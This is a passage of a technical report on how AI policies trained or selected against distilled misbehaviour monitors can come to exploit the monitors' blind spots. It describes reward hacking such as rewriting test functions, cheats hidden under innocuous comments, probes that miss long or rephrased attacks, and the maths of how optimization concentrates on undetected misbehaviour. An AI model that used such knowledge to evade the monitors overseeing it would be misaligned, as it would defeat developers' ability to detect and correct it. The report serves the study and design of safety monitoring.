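# How a policy can exploit a monitor distilled from a stronger model

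## What a distilled monitor is and how a policy can exploit it

A distilled monitor is a small AI model that a developer trains to imitate the judgements of a larger, stronger model and then uses to check the behaviour of another AI system. In distillation, the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. Researchers call the monitored system the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A monitor is any model that reads the policy's outputs, written reasoning or internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) and scores them for misbehaviour. Some monitors are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score another model's text. Others are activation probes, which are very small classifiers that take the activations as input.

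*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives an example of the behaviour a monitor should catch. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, writes solutions to programming problems and earns reward when its code passes a set of tests. A loophole lets it redefine `run_tests()`, the function that runs those tests, so that any code passes. A strong teacher might well detect this tampering, and a student might too, except perhaps when the tampering appears under a tidy comment about refactoring. If the student does miss such cases, and the policy's training or selection depends on the student's verdict, the policy can come to produce more of them.

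Developers distill a monitor instead of using the teacher directly mostly to save money and time. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether step-by-step instructions contained a critical failure, at about $15 for 7,000 judgements. That price is low for one test but high when the judge has to score every output of long training runs, so they distilled GPT-5's verdicts into a model with 8 billion parameters. The student judge in *VeriFine* (2026), which scores reasoning about driving, runs about 300 times faster than its teacher. In deployed products, monitoring adds to the cost of every conversation. An earlier generation of safety classifiers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added 23% to the computing cost, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

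### From teacher to student

Distillation starts with a collection of transcripts. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, gathered roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The source of the transcripts matters because the student learns the teacher's judgement only on the kinds of text it sees. Cheating that models produce on request can differ from cheating they later learn in training, and *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites a finding that monitors trained on requested cheating may miss the learned kind.

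The teacher then labels the collection with either hard labels, which are 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for none, or soft labels, which are probabilities such as 0.7. Soft labels preserve the teacher's uncertainty about borderline cases. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, trained a probe on a larger classifier's soft labels. Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier, as the teacher, and it labelled everything in about eight hours on one modest graphics card.

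Next the developer trains the student to match the labels. Both *VeriFine* and Cruz Filho and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which for one yes-or-no label is

$$\ell = -\left[\tilde{y}\,\log p + (1-\tilde{y})\,\log(1-p)\right]$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the teacher's label and $p$ is the student's probability of misbehaviour. If the teacher's label is 1, a student that answers 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and a student that answers 0.1 incurs a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring the average loss down. The formula has no term for whether the policy in fact misbehaved. The teacher's opinion stands in for that throughout.

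Finally, the developer chooses a threshold. The student returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score above the threshold counts as a flag. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary, which separates flagged inputs from cleared ones. Two rates measure how well the boundary is placed. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent transcripts that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of misbehaving transcripts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either. Developers often decide first how many false alarms they will tolerate, then accept the resulting recall. For example, Wong and colleagues set their thresholds at a 5% false-positive rate on validation data, while Cunningham and colleagues allowed flags on 0.1% of a set of ordinary chatbot conversations.

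The student with the fewest false alarms in Cruz Filho and colleagues' results has half a billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 23 of 600 harmless prompts (3.8%) and 4,078 of 5,761 harmful ones (70.8%). Its teacher, which is sixteen times larger, flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts and 73.6% of the harmful ones, so on these numbers the student seems to lose little by being smaller.

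But a recall of 70.8% is an average over one fixed set of prompts, not the chance that any given harmful prompt raises a flag. With fixed scores and a fixed threshold, the monitor catches some prompts every time and misses the others every time. If its inputs shift towards the kinds it misses, recall falls even though the monitor hasn't changed. An outside attacker can cause that shift, and so can a change in the policy.

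### Two layers of error

A student can be wrong because it fails to reproduce its teacher's verdict or because it reproduces a verdict that is itself wrong. The student-teacher gap is the set of inputs on which their verdicts differ, and the teacher error is the set on which the teacher's verdict is wrong. When the student's verdict is in doubt, the obvious remedy is a teacher re-check, which sends the case to the teacher and treats the teacher's verdict as final. The invented transcripts below come from a coding agent asked to fix a bug.

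| | What the policy did | Misbehaviour? | Teacher | Student | After a teacher re-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed the bug | No | Clears | Clears | Still right |
| B | Deleted the failing test | Yes | Flags | Flags | Still right |
| C | Made the test always pass, under a long comment about refactoring | Yes | Flags | Clears | Repaired |
| D | Fixed the bug and named a variable `hack` | No | Clears | Flags | Repaired |
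| E | Copied the expected answers into a table called `cache` | Yes | Clears | Clears | Still wrong |
| F | Switched off a slow test without mentioning it | Yes | Clears | Flags | Now wrong |

The re-check corrects C and D, where the student disagreed with a teacher that was right. It cannot help with E, because the student and teacher agree there and comparing them would not flag the case. In F, the student happened to be right, and the re-check replaces its correct answer with the teacher's wrong one.

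Chang and colleagues compared their student with its teacher, GPT-5, on 200 sets of instructions with human labels. The student agreed with GPT-5 in 90.5% of cases and with the human majority in 80.5%, while GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 83.0%. Because every verdict is yes or no, these percentages determine how the errors overlap. Judged against the human majority, the student made 39 errors. GPT-5 made the same error in 27 of those cases and was right in the other 12, but it was wrong in 7 cases that the student got right. Sending all 200 cases to GPT-5 would therefore correct 12 of the student's errors, leave 27 and add 7 new ones. Some of the 27 shared errors may reflect honest disagreement, since individual annotators matched their colleagues only 85% to 88% of the time.

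Finding a teacher's errors requires knowledge from another source. Cruz Filho and colleagues, who call the teacher "a ceiling," kept it away from their test set because teacher-written labels would have made every score a measure of agreement with the teacher. They also found two of its blind spots in training data whose correct labels were known from how the data was made. The teacher too often left synthetic records full of personal details unflagged, and it marked some prompts from attack collections as safe, although these prompts were harmful by construction. The researchers corrected those labels, but the correction covers only the blind spots that the data happened to expose.

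### Watching and rewarding

How much these errors matter depends on how the monitor's score is used. In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy produces outputs, a reward function scores each one, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the intended task, as with the redefined `run_tests()`. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes the standard way to train such models, in which the reward depends on the final answer. Training therefore doesn't directly reward or penalize the reasoning, which makes the reasoning useful for a monitor to read. Rewarding the answers can still change the reasoning indirectly,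 because the same parameters produce both.

In the first use of a monitor, its score goes to a log or a human reviewer, and no training update depends on it. In the second, the reward includes a penalty for outputs the monitor flags. Wong and colleagues also study a variant that drops flagged examples from the update instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts and a monitor flags 90 of those cheats. If training penalizes flagged attempts, an update makes the 90 flagged cheats less probable and the other 10, which receive full reward, more probable. If a cheat that passes the monitor earns more reward than an honest attempt, repeated updates can turn cheats like those 10 into the policy's usual behaviour. If training drops the flagged examples instead, the 90 have no effect on the update, and the other 10 still receive full reward. Wong and colleagues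 use the term "monitor evasion" for cases where a policy learns to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy.

None of this requires the policy to plan or to represent the monitor internally. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that retaining high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on a scorer's mistakes. By Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. Transcripts with few flags tended to show good behaviour when the developer tested the monitor, but this may not hold for a policy trained to produce few flags.

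Chang and colleagues saw a mild case when they used their distilled judge as a reward. Without a separate term to control length, the policies wrote instructions 1.34 to 1.53 times as long as the reference text, and their scores rose in a way that looked like length gaming. With the length control, the gains were smaller, and they held up when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro re-scored the same outputs. So optimizing a distilled judge doesn't always lead to bad results. It is unclear which layer of error caused the longer instructions, since large judges are also known to favour long answers.

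Even a monitor used only for observation can put pressure on the policy, because developers act on its reports. They patch the problems it finds, use its results to choose training methods, and suppress flagged outputs, and each step favours misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Schulz calls these selection effects. For example, a developer might save several checkpoints (copies of the policy from different stages of training) and release the one with the fewest flags. That checkpoint may be the best behaved, or its misbehaviour may be the hardest for the monitor to detect, and the developer can't tell which from the flag count.

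Retries work in a similar way. Suppose the policy from the example tries again after every flag, and the monitor also flags 45 of its 900 honest attempts. Cheating then falls from 10% of attempts to about 1.2% of delivered answers. This is a real improvement, but the monitor flags none of the cheating that remains. If the developer then trains a new policy on the transcripts that passed, all the cheating in the new training data is of a kind the monitor misses.

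Best-of-n sampling applies more optimization pressure. The system draws n outputs and returns the one that the scorer rates highest. A flawed output that turns up once in 1,000 draws will appear in about one in ten batches of 100, and if the scorer overrates it enough to rank it first, the user gets it. Revising a prompt can have the same effect as revising parameters. Wahi reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

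The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that using a detector to select models is not just a slower form of training against it. Suppose one training idea in ten yields an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule: of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. If the developer instead trains against the test, and any failing model needs only a small change of parameters to pass, the chance probably stays near the original 10%. The post acknowledges that this second estimate is an intuition about how training would go.

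The example assumes a fresh random draw each time. In practice, according to the post, developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, which partly optimizes for the test. The advantage also shrinks when good models are rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, discarding failures raises the aligned share to about 2%. Even so, discarding a flagged model does not teach the next one how to pass, whereas a penalty inside RL acts on the policy at every update. The optimization pressure on a watching monitor increases with the number of selection rounds and with how much each round guides the next.

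### How close the evidence comes

This report concerns cases with three features: the monitor was actually distilled from a stronger model, it scores misbehaviour, and the policy it oversees has been optimized against it. Most published evidence comes from cases with only two of these features.

Studies that compare students with their teachers on fixed test sets, such as the one by Cruz Filho and colleagues, involve real distillation but no policy that adapts. Experiments with reward models are closer in structure to a policy exploiting a distilled monitor. A large model labels the data, smaller models learn from the labels, and researchers optimize a policy against the smaller models. In some runs, the small model's score goes on rising after the large model's starts to fall. However, these scores measure answer quality, as does the judge used by Chang and colleagues.

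Experiments that penalize reward hacking have the other two features. They place a misbehaviour monitor inside the training loop, but the monitor usually isn't distilled. Wong and colleagues use a prompted 235-billion-parameter model to judge a 4-billion-parameter policy, and they train their probe on labelled datasets from outside the coding task. Developers' accounts of their own training runs cover full-scale models but lack experimental controls. Trials of defences such as those of Cunningham and colleagues do test distilled classifiers against determined opponents, but the opponents are people writing prompts.

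## How far small monitors diverge from their teachers

Most published evaluations of small monitors report accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match the correct label. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the student and the teacher return the same verdict, whether or not that verdict is right:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{S(x_i)=T(x_i)\}$$

Here $S(x_i)$ and $T(x_i)$ are the two verdicts on input $x_i$, and the term in the sum is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. If every verdict is yes or no, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. Let $g$ be the share of inputs on which only the teacher is right, and $h$ the share on which only the student is right. Then

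$$1-A = g+h \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{acc}_T-\mathrm{acc}_S = g-h$$

Comparing accuracies therefore gives only the difference between $g$ and $h$. Two models with equal accuracy might disagree on 2% of inputs or on 40%. The most important quantity for a distilled monitor is the misbehaviour that the teacher would flag but the student passes, which is part of $g$.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured both quantities in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* In one test, small networks classified film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and a student of the same design on 80.4%. Judged by accuracy alone, the student was slightly better than its teacher, but the two agreed on only 86.5% of reviews. By the formulas above, the student was wrong and the teacher right on about 6.3% of reviews, and the reverse was true on about 7.3%.

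High agreement can mislead too, because two models that are each right on 95% of inputs must agree on at least 90% of them, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues controlled for this by testing students of a different teacher, which often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Student size does not explain the gap well. On a task with 100 kinds of images, a student the same size as its teacher agreed with it on less than 80% of test images, and doubling a student's depth added only two or three points. More varied training data helped a little. The main obstacle was that students did not match their teachers even on the training examples. In one case, agreement on those examples rose only from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000. A student that started with parameters fairly close to the teacher's final ones reached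 nearly 100%, so a matching solution existed, but ordinary training failed to find it. These were small networks, and agreement exceeded 99% on handwritten digits, so the exact rates can't be assumed to hold for language models.

Later, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement between students and teachers always fell short of 100%, though on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. This link looks weaker for language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made students' written reasoning more like their teachers', but this similarity had no statistically significant correlation with performance. That study compared reasoning text, and two monitors can reach the same verdict by different reasoning. Chang and colleagues measured agreement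 on verdicts, which is more relevant to monitors. The judge they distilled from GPT-5 gave the same verdict as GPT-5 in 90.5% of cases.

Developers of safety classifiers usually report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives average F1 gains of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 points after distillation for a 4-billion-parameter model, and attributes them to the removal of noisy labels. These gains don't measure how often the model agrees with its teacher.

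### A classifier for ordinary processors

Cruz Filho and colleagues distilled classifiers small enough to run without a graphics card. To choose a teacher, they tested how well candidates sorted independently labeled harmful prompts into seven categories. The main score was macro-F1, the average of the seven F1 scores, which weights rare and common categories equally. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest macro-F1 (0.517) and the lowest false-positive rate on harmless prompts (6.8%). It also produced labels for rare categories that the 1-billion-parameter version mostly missed. The researchers' hardware could not run larger candidates efficiently, so whether a larger teacher would produce better students remains untested.

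The benchmark's labels came from public datasets, and the researchers mapped those datasets' categories onto the seven. The teacher did not help label the benchmark, so the published scores measure accuracy against those labels. The paper does not report how often student and teacher agree. Nobody checked the mapping against human judgement, so some of the measured errors may come from wrong labels.

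| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, standard prompts | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | False positives, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 500 million | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM-L6 | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% |
| BiLSTM | 4 million | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% |
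| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% |
| Word and letter statistics | n/a | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |

As students shrink from 500 million to 22 million parameters, macro-F1 on standard prompts barely changes, but false positives rise more than fivefold. The best student on standard prompts is a baseline that counts short sequences of words and letters, and it flags a quarter of the harmless prompts. Many of the harmless prompts resemble violations on the surface, so they are likely to mislead a method that relies on word counts. The macro-F1 columns cover only harmful prompts, so they don't measure these false positives. DistilBERT's lead over the teacher on adversarial prompts is within sampling error.

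The gap between teacher and student also varies by category, which the averages don't show. On self-harm, the rarest harmful category in the training data with about 1,300 examples, F1 is 0.684 for the teacher and 0.542 for the 500-million-parameter student. DistilBERT nearly matches the teacher there, at 0.671, but on harmful advice it scores 0.309 to the teacher's 0.416, while the larger student does no worse than the teacher. These figures are rough because each category has only 76 to 300 test prompts, but they suggest that two students of the same teacher can fall short of it in different categories.

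The failure to catch harmful advice is mostly teacher error. On the full benchmark, every model, including the teacher, caught only about 14% of it, which Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute to the category's definition. When the models erred on harmful text, they mostly returned no flag rather than the wrong category, so a system that acts on flags would have let the text through.

For the simpler decision to block or pass, the published counts limit how many harmful prompts the teacher could catch that a student misses. The teacher flagged 163 more harmful prompts than the 500-million-parameter student did, so it caught at least 163 that the student missed. It caught at most 1,683 of these, the total number the student missed. DistilBERT flagged 4,442 prompts, more than the teacher did, but the teacher could still have flagged as many as 1,319 of the prompts DistilBERT missed. A developer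 with both sets of verdicts could replace these ranges with exact numbers without further labelling.

Choices made after the teacher's work is done can also change the gap between student and teacher. About two-thirds of the training data was harmless, so the researchers gave rare harmful categories extra weight in the loss. Without that weighting, one small student's recall on harmful prompts fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. Compressing the 500-million-parameter student to 8-bit numbers, the form in which it would run on a modest processor, lowered its macro-F1 on standard prompts from 0.503 to 0.467. Measuring fidelity before compression therefore doesn't show how closely the monitor in use matches its teacher.

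### Probes on inputs unlike their training data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens to activation probes when their inputs change. The probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and the findings informed the probes that Google deployed. These probes are small monitors, but they are not strictly distilled, because security experts labelled the attack prompts. They also monitor what users write rather than what the policy produces.

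Each probe takes the activations for every token (a word or part of a word) from a layer halfway through the model, scores each token, and combines the scores into one for the prompt. The simplest probe averages over all tokens, and an attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. A MultiMax probe has several learned scoring rules and adds up the highest token score under each. For further tests, the researchers selected a probe that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

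The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It had no long prompts, because training on them cost 22 times as much. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000. All columns but the last in the table below give the share of attacks missed. "Rewritten attacks" are requests that another Gemini model rephrased to escape detection.

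| Monitor | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks | False positives, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
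| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The plain average misses attacks in long prompts because the other tokens dilute the attack's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes up 200 tokens that score +5 each, that all other tokens score −1, and that the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is +0.2, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, and the probe misses the same attack. Taking the maximum removes the dilution but causes false alarms, since any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long harmless prompt might score high by accident. One MultiMax variant flagged 82% of the long harmless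 prompts.

The ten-token windows largely solve the length problem without long training data, but they don't solve the others. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over two-fifths of the rewritten ones. These misses are partly due to the choice of threshold, because Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on everyday traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. Many of the differences among the better monitors are within the error bars, but the attention probe's jump from 10% to 88% is not. A developer who had tested that probe only on short prompts would not have seen the jump.

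Comparing the probes with prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not their teacher, shows how a small monitor can differ from a much larger one. The miss rates imply that Flash caught and the selected probe missed at least 21.8% of the rewritten attacks that reached the test. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, where it caught and Flash missed at least 6.3%. Such differences are one reason developers build cascades, which send a small monitor's doubtful cases to a larger model.

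### Searching for inputs in the gap

Every rate so far depends on which inputs were in a test set. An adversarial input in the student-teacher gap is one that someone or something has sought out because the teacher would flag it but the student passes it. A student that agrees with its teacher on 99% of a test set may still pass many such inputs, since any test set covers a tiny fraction of possible texts.

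The idea of looking for a student monitor's divergences from its teacher in order to repair the student is fairly old. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model, the model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning. People would review the failures and add them to the training data. The paper warned that this might require more data than developers could afford.

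Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran an automated version in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. In their controlled experiment, a 70-billion-parameter teacher reward model labelled pairs of answers, and 8-billion-parameter students learned from those labels. This is real distillation, but the students learned to judge answer quality, so the gap consists of poor answers that the student overrates. Under their strict criterion, a search succeeded if the student scored an answer above the average for that prompt while the teacher scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

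The search succeeded on all 128 test prompts with four attempts per prompt. Two older techniques, designed to fool text classifiers, never met the strict criterion. So the student had exploitable errors close to every prompt tested, and a weaker search would have missed them all.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large published reward models, with no teacher available to check whether the attacks succeeded. Human annotators confirmed success in 100% of cases for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. For the 70-billion model, the language model DeepSeek-R1 confirmed only 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. The researchers suspect that adversarial answers also fool LLM judges, in which case the measured success rates would include errors by the models standing in for the teacher. The test for success can also be flawed. An automated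 search that Kramár and colleagues ran against Gemini sometimes earned credit for producing no response, until they changed the scoring.

To repair the students, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the discovered failures to the training data and trained new reward models from scratch. After two rounds, the search for failures no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, though the method used about three times as much compute as the standard procedure. Adding much more adversarial data made results worse, probably because the examples were too similar. The repair made a large difference to policy training but only raised the score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

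The gap may remain even though the search found no more successful attacks after two rounds. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that every reward model involved overrates. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) avoids this dependence on reward models. One model corrupts correct reasoning steps, another tries to spot the errors, and the rewards depend on whether a step is actually valid. This requires a way to check validity, which is easier to find in mathematics than in judgements about misbehaviour.

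Even when a search often succeeds, a policy may be less likely to find the same inputs. The search is rewarded for locating the gap, while a policy in training is rewarded for a high score, which it may get more easily through honest good work. Bukharin and colleagues tested this directly by also training an ordinary policy on the student's score for 150 steps, three times the length that gave the best results. Its answers met the strict criterion on only 1.3% of test prompts. Most were good answers with small quirks such as excessive formatting. With the large published reward models, where training ran for 240 steps and the criterion was looser, human annotators confirmed failures in 18% to 24% of cases. Both runs were short, and a policy that trains for longer has many more chances to come across an error and be rewarded for it.

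## How optimization finds the gaps, in theory

Call an output a gap output if the teacher would flag it as misbehaviour but the student passes it, and let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's outputs that are gap outputs. A small $p$ gives less protection than it seems to, because optimization can make gap outputs more common. The size of the increase depends on how much training is allowed to change the policy and how much higher gap outputs score than the alternatives.

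Developers usually measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the trained one, and the sum runs over all possible outputs $y$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. Many training methods penalize or cap it. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the hope is that a policy close to its starting point will keep producing the kind of text on which the scorer is accurate.

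### What a KL budget allows

Suppose training may spend at most $K$ nats. The cheapest way to raise the share of gap outputs from $p$ to $q$ is to multiply the probability of every gap output by one factor and the probability of everything else by another. Reshuffling probabilities inside either group would only add to the cost. The policy can therefore reach any $q$ that satisfies

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;K$$

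With $p$ = 1% and $K$ = 0.5, the largest such $q$ is about 22%. Moving wholly into the gap ($q$ = 1) requires a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$, or 4.6 nats.

| Gap share at the start | Largest share within 0.5 nats | Cost of reaching 50% | Cost of reaching 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 1.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 0.1% | 13% | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 0.01% | 9% | 3.9 nats | 9.2 nats |

Shrinking the gap a hundredfold only lowers the share of outputs that a policy can move into it with half a nat of KL divergence from 22% to 9%, because the divergence required depends on the logarithm of $p$. A more faithful student therefore helps, but by much less than the reduction in its error rate.

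These KL divergences are for whole outputs. An output's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, so 4.6 nats over 500 tokens averages less than 0.01 nats per token. A developer who watches a per-token average could easily overlook a change that large.

The formula gives an upper bound, and the actual change may be smaller. The same half nat of KL divergence could come from a change of tone unrelated to misbehaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) notes that some changes raise the KL divergence without improving any score, while a tiny, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. Whether training pushes the policy toward the gap depends on the scores.

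### Selecting and training against the score

Best-of-n sampling can reach rare outputs without any training. Let $p$ be 1 in 10,000. A developer who compares student and teacher on 1,000 ordinary outputs then has about a 90% chance of seeing no gap output at all. But if the system draws 10,000 outputs per prompt, the chance that at least one is a gap output is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

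If gap outputs outscore everything else, they will make up 63% of the returned outputs. The KL divergence is about 8.2 nats by the standard formula, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows to be an upper bound on the true value. A policy with a divergence of 8.2 nats that only shifted probability toward gap outputs could raise the share to 92%. Best-of-n reaches a lower share because part of its divergence comes from favouring higher-scoring outputs within the gap and non-gap groups.

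The risk stays small with few draws. Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n can't multiply the probability of any output by more than n. If 0.01% of the policy's outputs fall in the monitor's gaps, sixteen draws could therefore raise that share to at most 0.16%.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy in true reward. The bound is the sum of two terms. One shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows as $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs. Ignoring constant factors, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001, this second term is 0.1 at 100 draws and 1, the entire scale,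 at 10,000 draws. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss does grow at about this rate. In those cases, the scorer's errors fall on responses that the starting policy rarely produces, so they hardly affect the scorer's average error.

Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n more favourably when they measure success by how often the chosen answer beats a reference answer. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible method, although too large an n still leads to reward hacking. They propose choosing at random among the top 1/M of the samples instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This multiplies the probability of any output by at most about M, however many samples the system draws. With M = 100, the share of outputs that fall in a gap could rise from 0.01% to about 1%.

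Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty seeks the policy with the highest value of the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If every gap output scores $\Delta$ more than every other output, then

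$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

An advantage of 1 at a penalty strength of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a gap output by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This raises a gap share of 1 in 10,000 to 69%. Doubling the penalty strength to 0.2 limits the share to 1.5%, while halving it to 0.05 raises the share to nearly 100%. The share passes 50% when $\Delta/\beta$ is near $\ln(1/p)$, which is 9.2 here. If the developer shrinks the gap tenfold, an extra advantage of 0.23 points cancels the improvement at a penalty strength of 0.1.

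The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it optimized the objective perfectly, but real runs stop earlier. If honest solutions score as well as undetected cheats, the cheats' share stays at $p$, and if honest solutions score better, it falls. That fits the result from Bukharin and colleagues, whose ordinary policy rarely landed in the gap during a short run. The danger is greatest on tasks that the policy can rarely do honestly, because a cheat that passes the monitor has a large advantage on them.

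### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Training optimizes the student's score, called the proxy score, which stands in for the teacher's score, called the gold score. As the proxy score climbs, the gold score may rise or fall, depending on why the two disagree. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind such disagreement, several of which can operate at once.

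Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal breaks down. The scorer may have learned a rule that fits only the range of its training examples, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. The breakdown can be sudden, so this type is harder to anticipate than the regressional type.

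Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose careful programmers write more comments, and a student monitor has learned to trust commented code. A policy that adds comments to a cheat raises its score without removing the cheat.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own goals. A policy that modelled its monitor and planned around it would be an example. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak. They warned that the trends they measured might break down once models became capable of it.

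Only the regressional type has a simple exact formula. Let $X$ be the gold score and $Z$ the student's error, so that the proxy score is $X+Z$. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and that the error is independent of the gold score. For normal variables, the average of one given the other lies on a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. The known quantity here is the proxy score. Its covariance with $X$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, because independent noise adds nothing, so

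$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=c]=c\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the error has a quarter of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score adds 0.8 points of gold score, and if it has four times the variance, each adds 0.2. More noise shrinks this gain but never makes it negative, so noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues did see gold scores peak and then fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

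Noise with another distribution can do more harm and even eliminate all the gain from optimization. But as long as the error is independent of the gold score, a better output is at least as likely to clear any threshold as a worse one, so the outputs that clear it can't be worse on average than the starting policy's.

### Random errors and patterned errors

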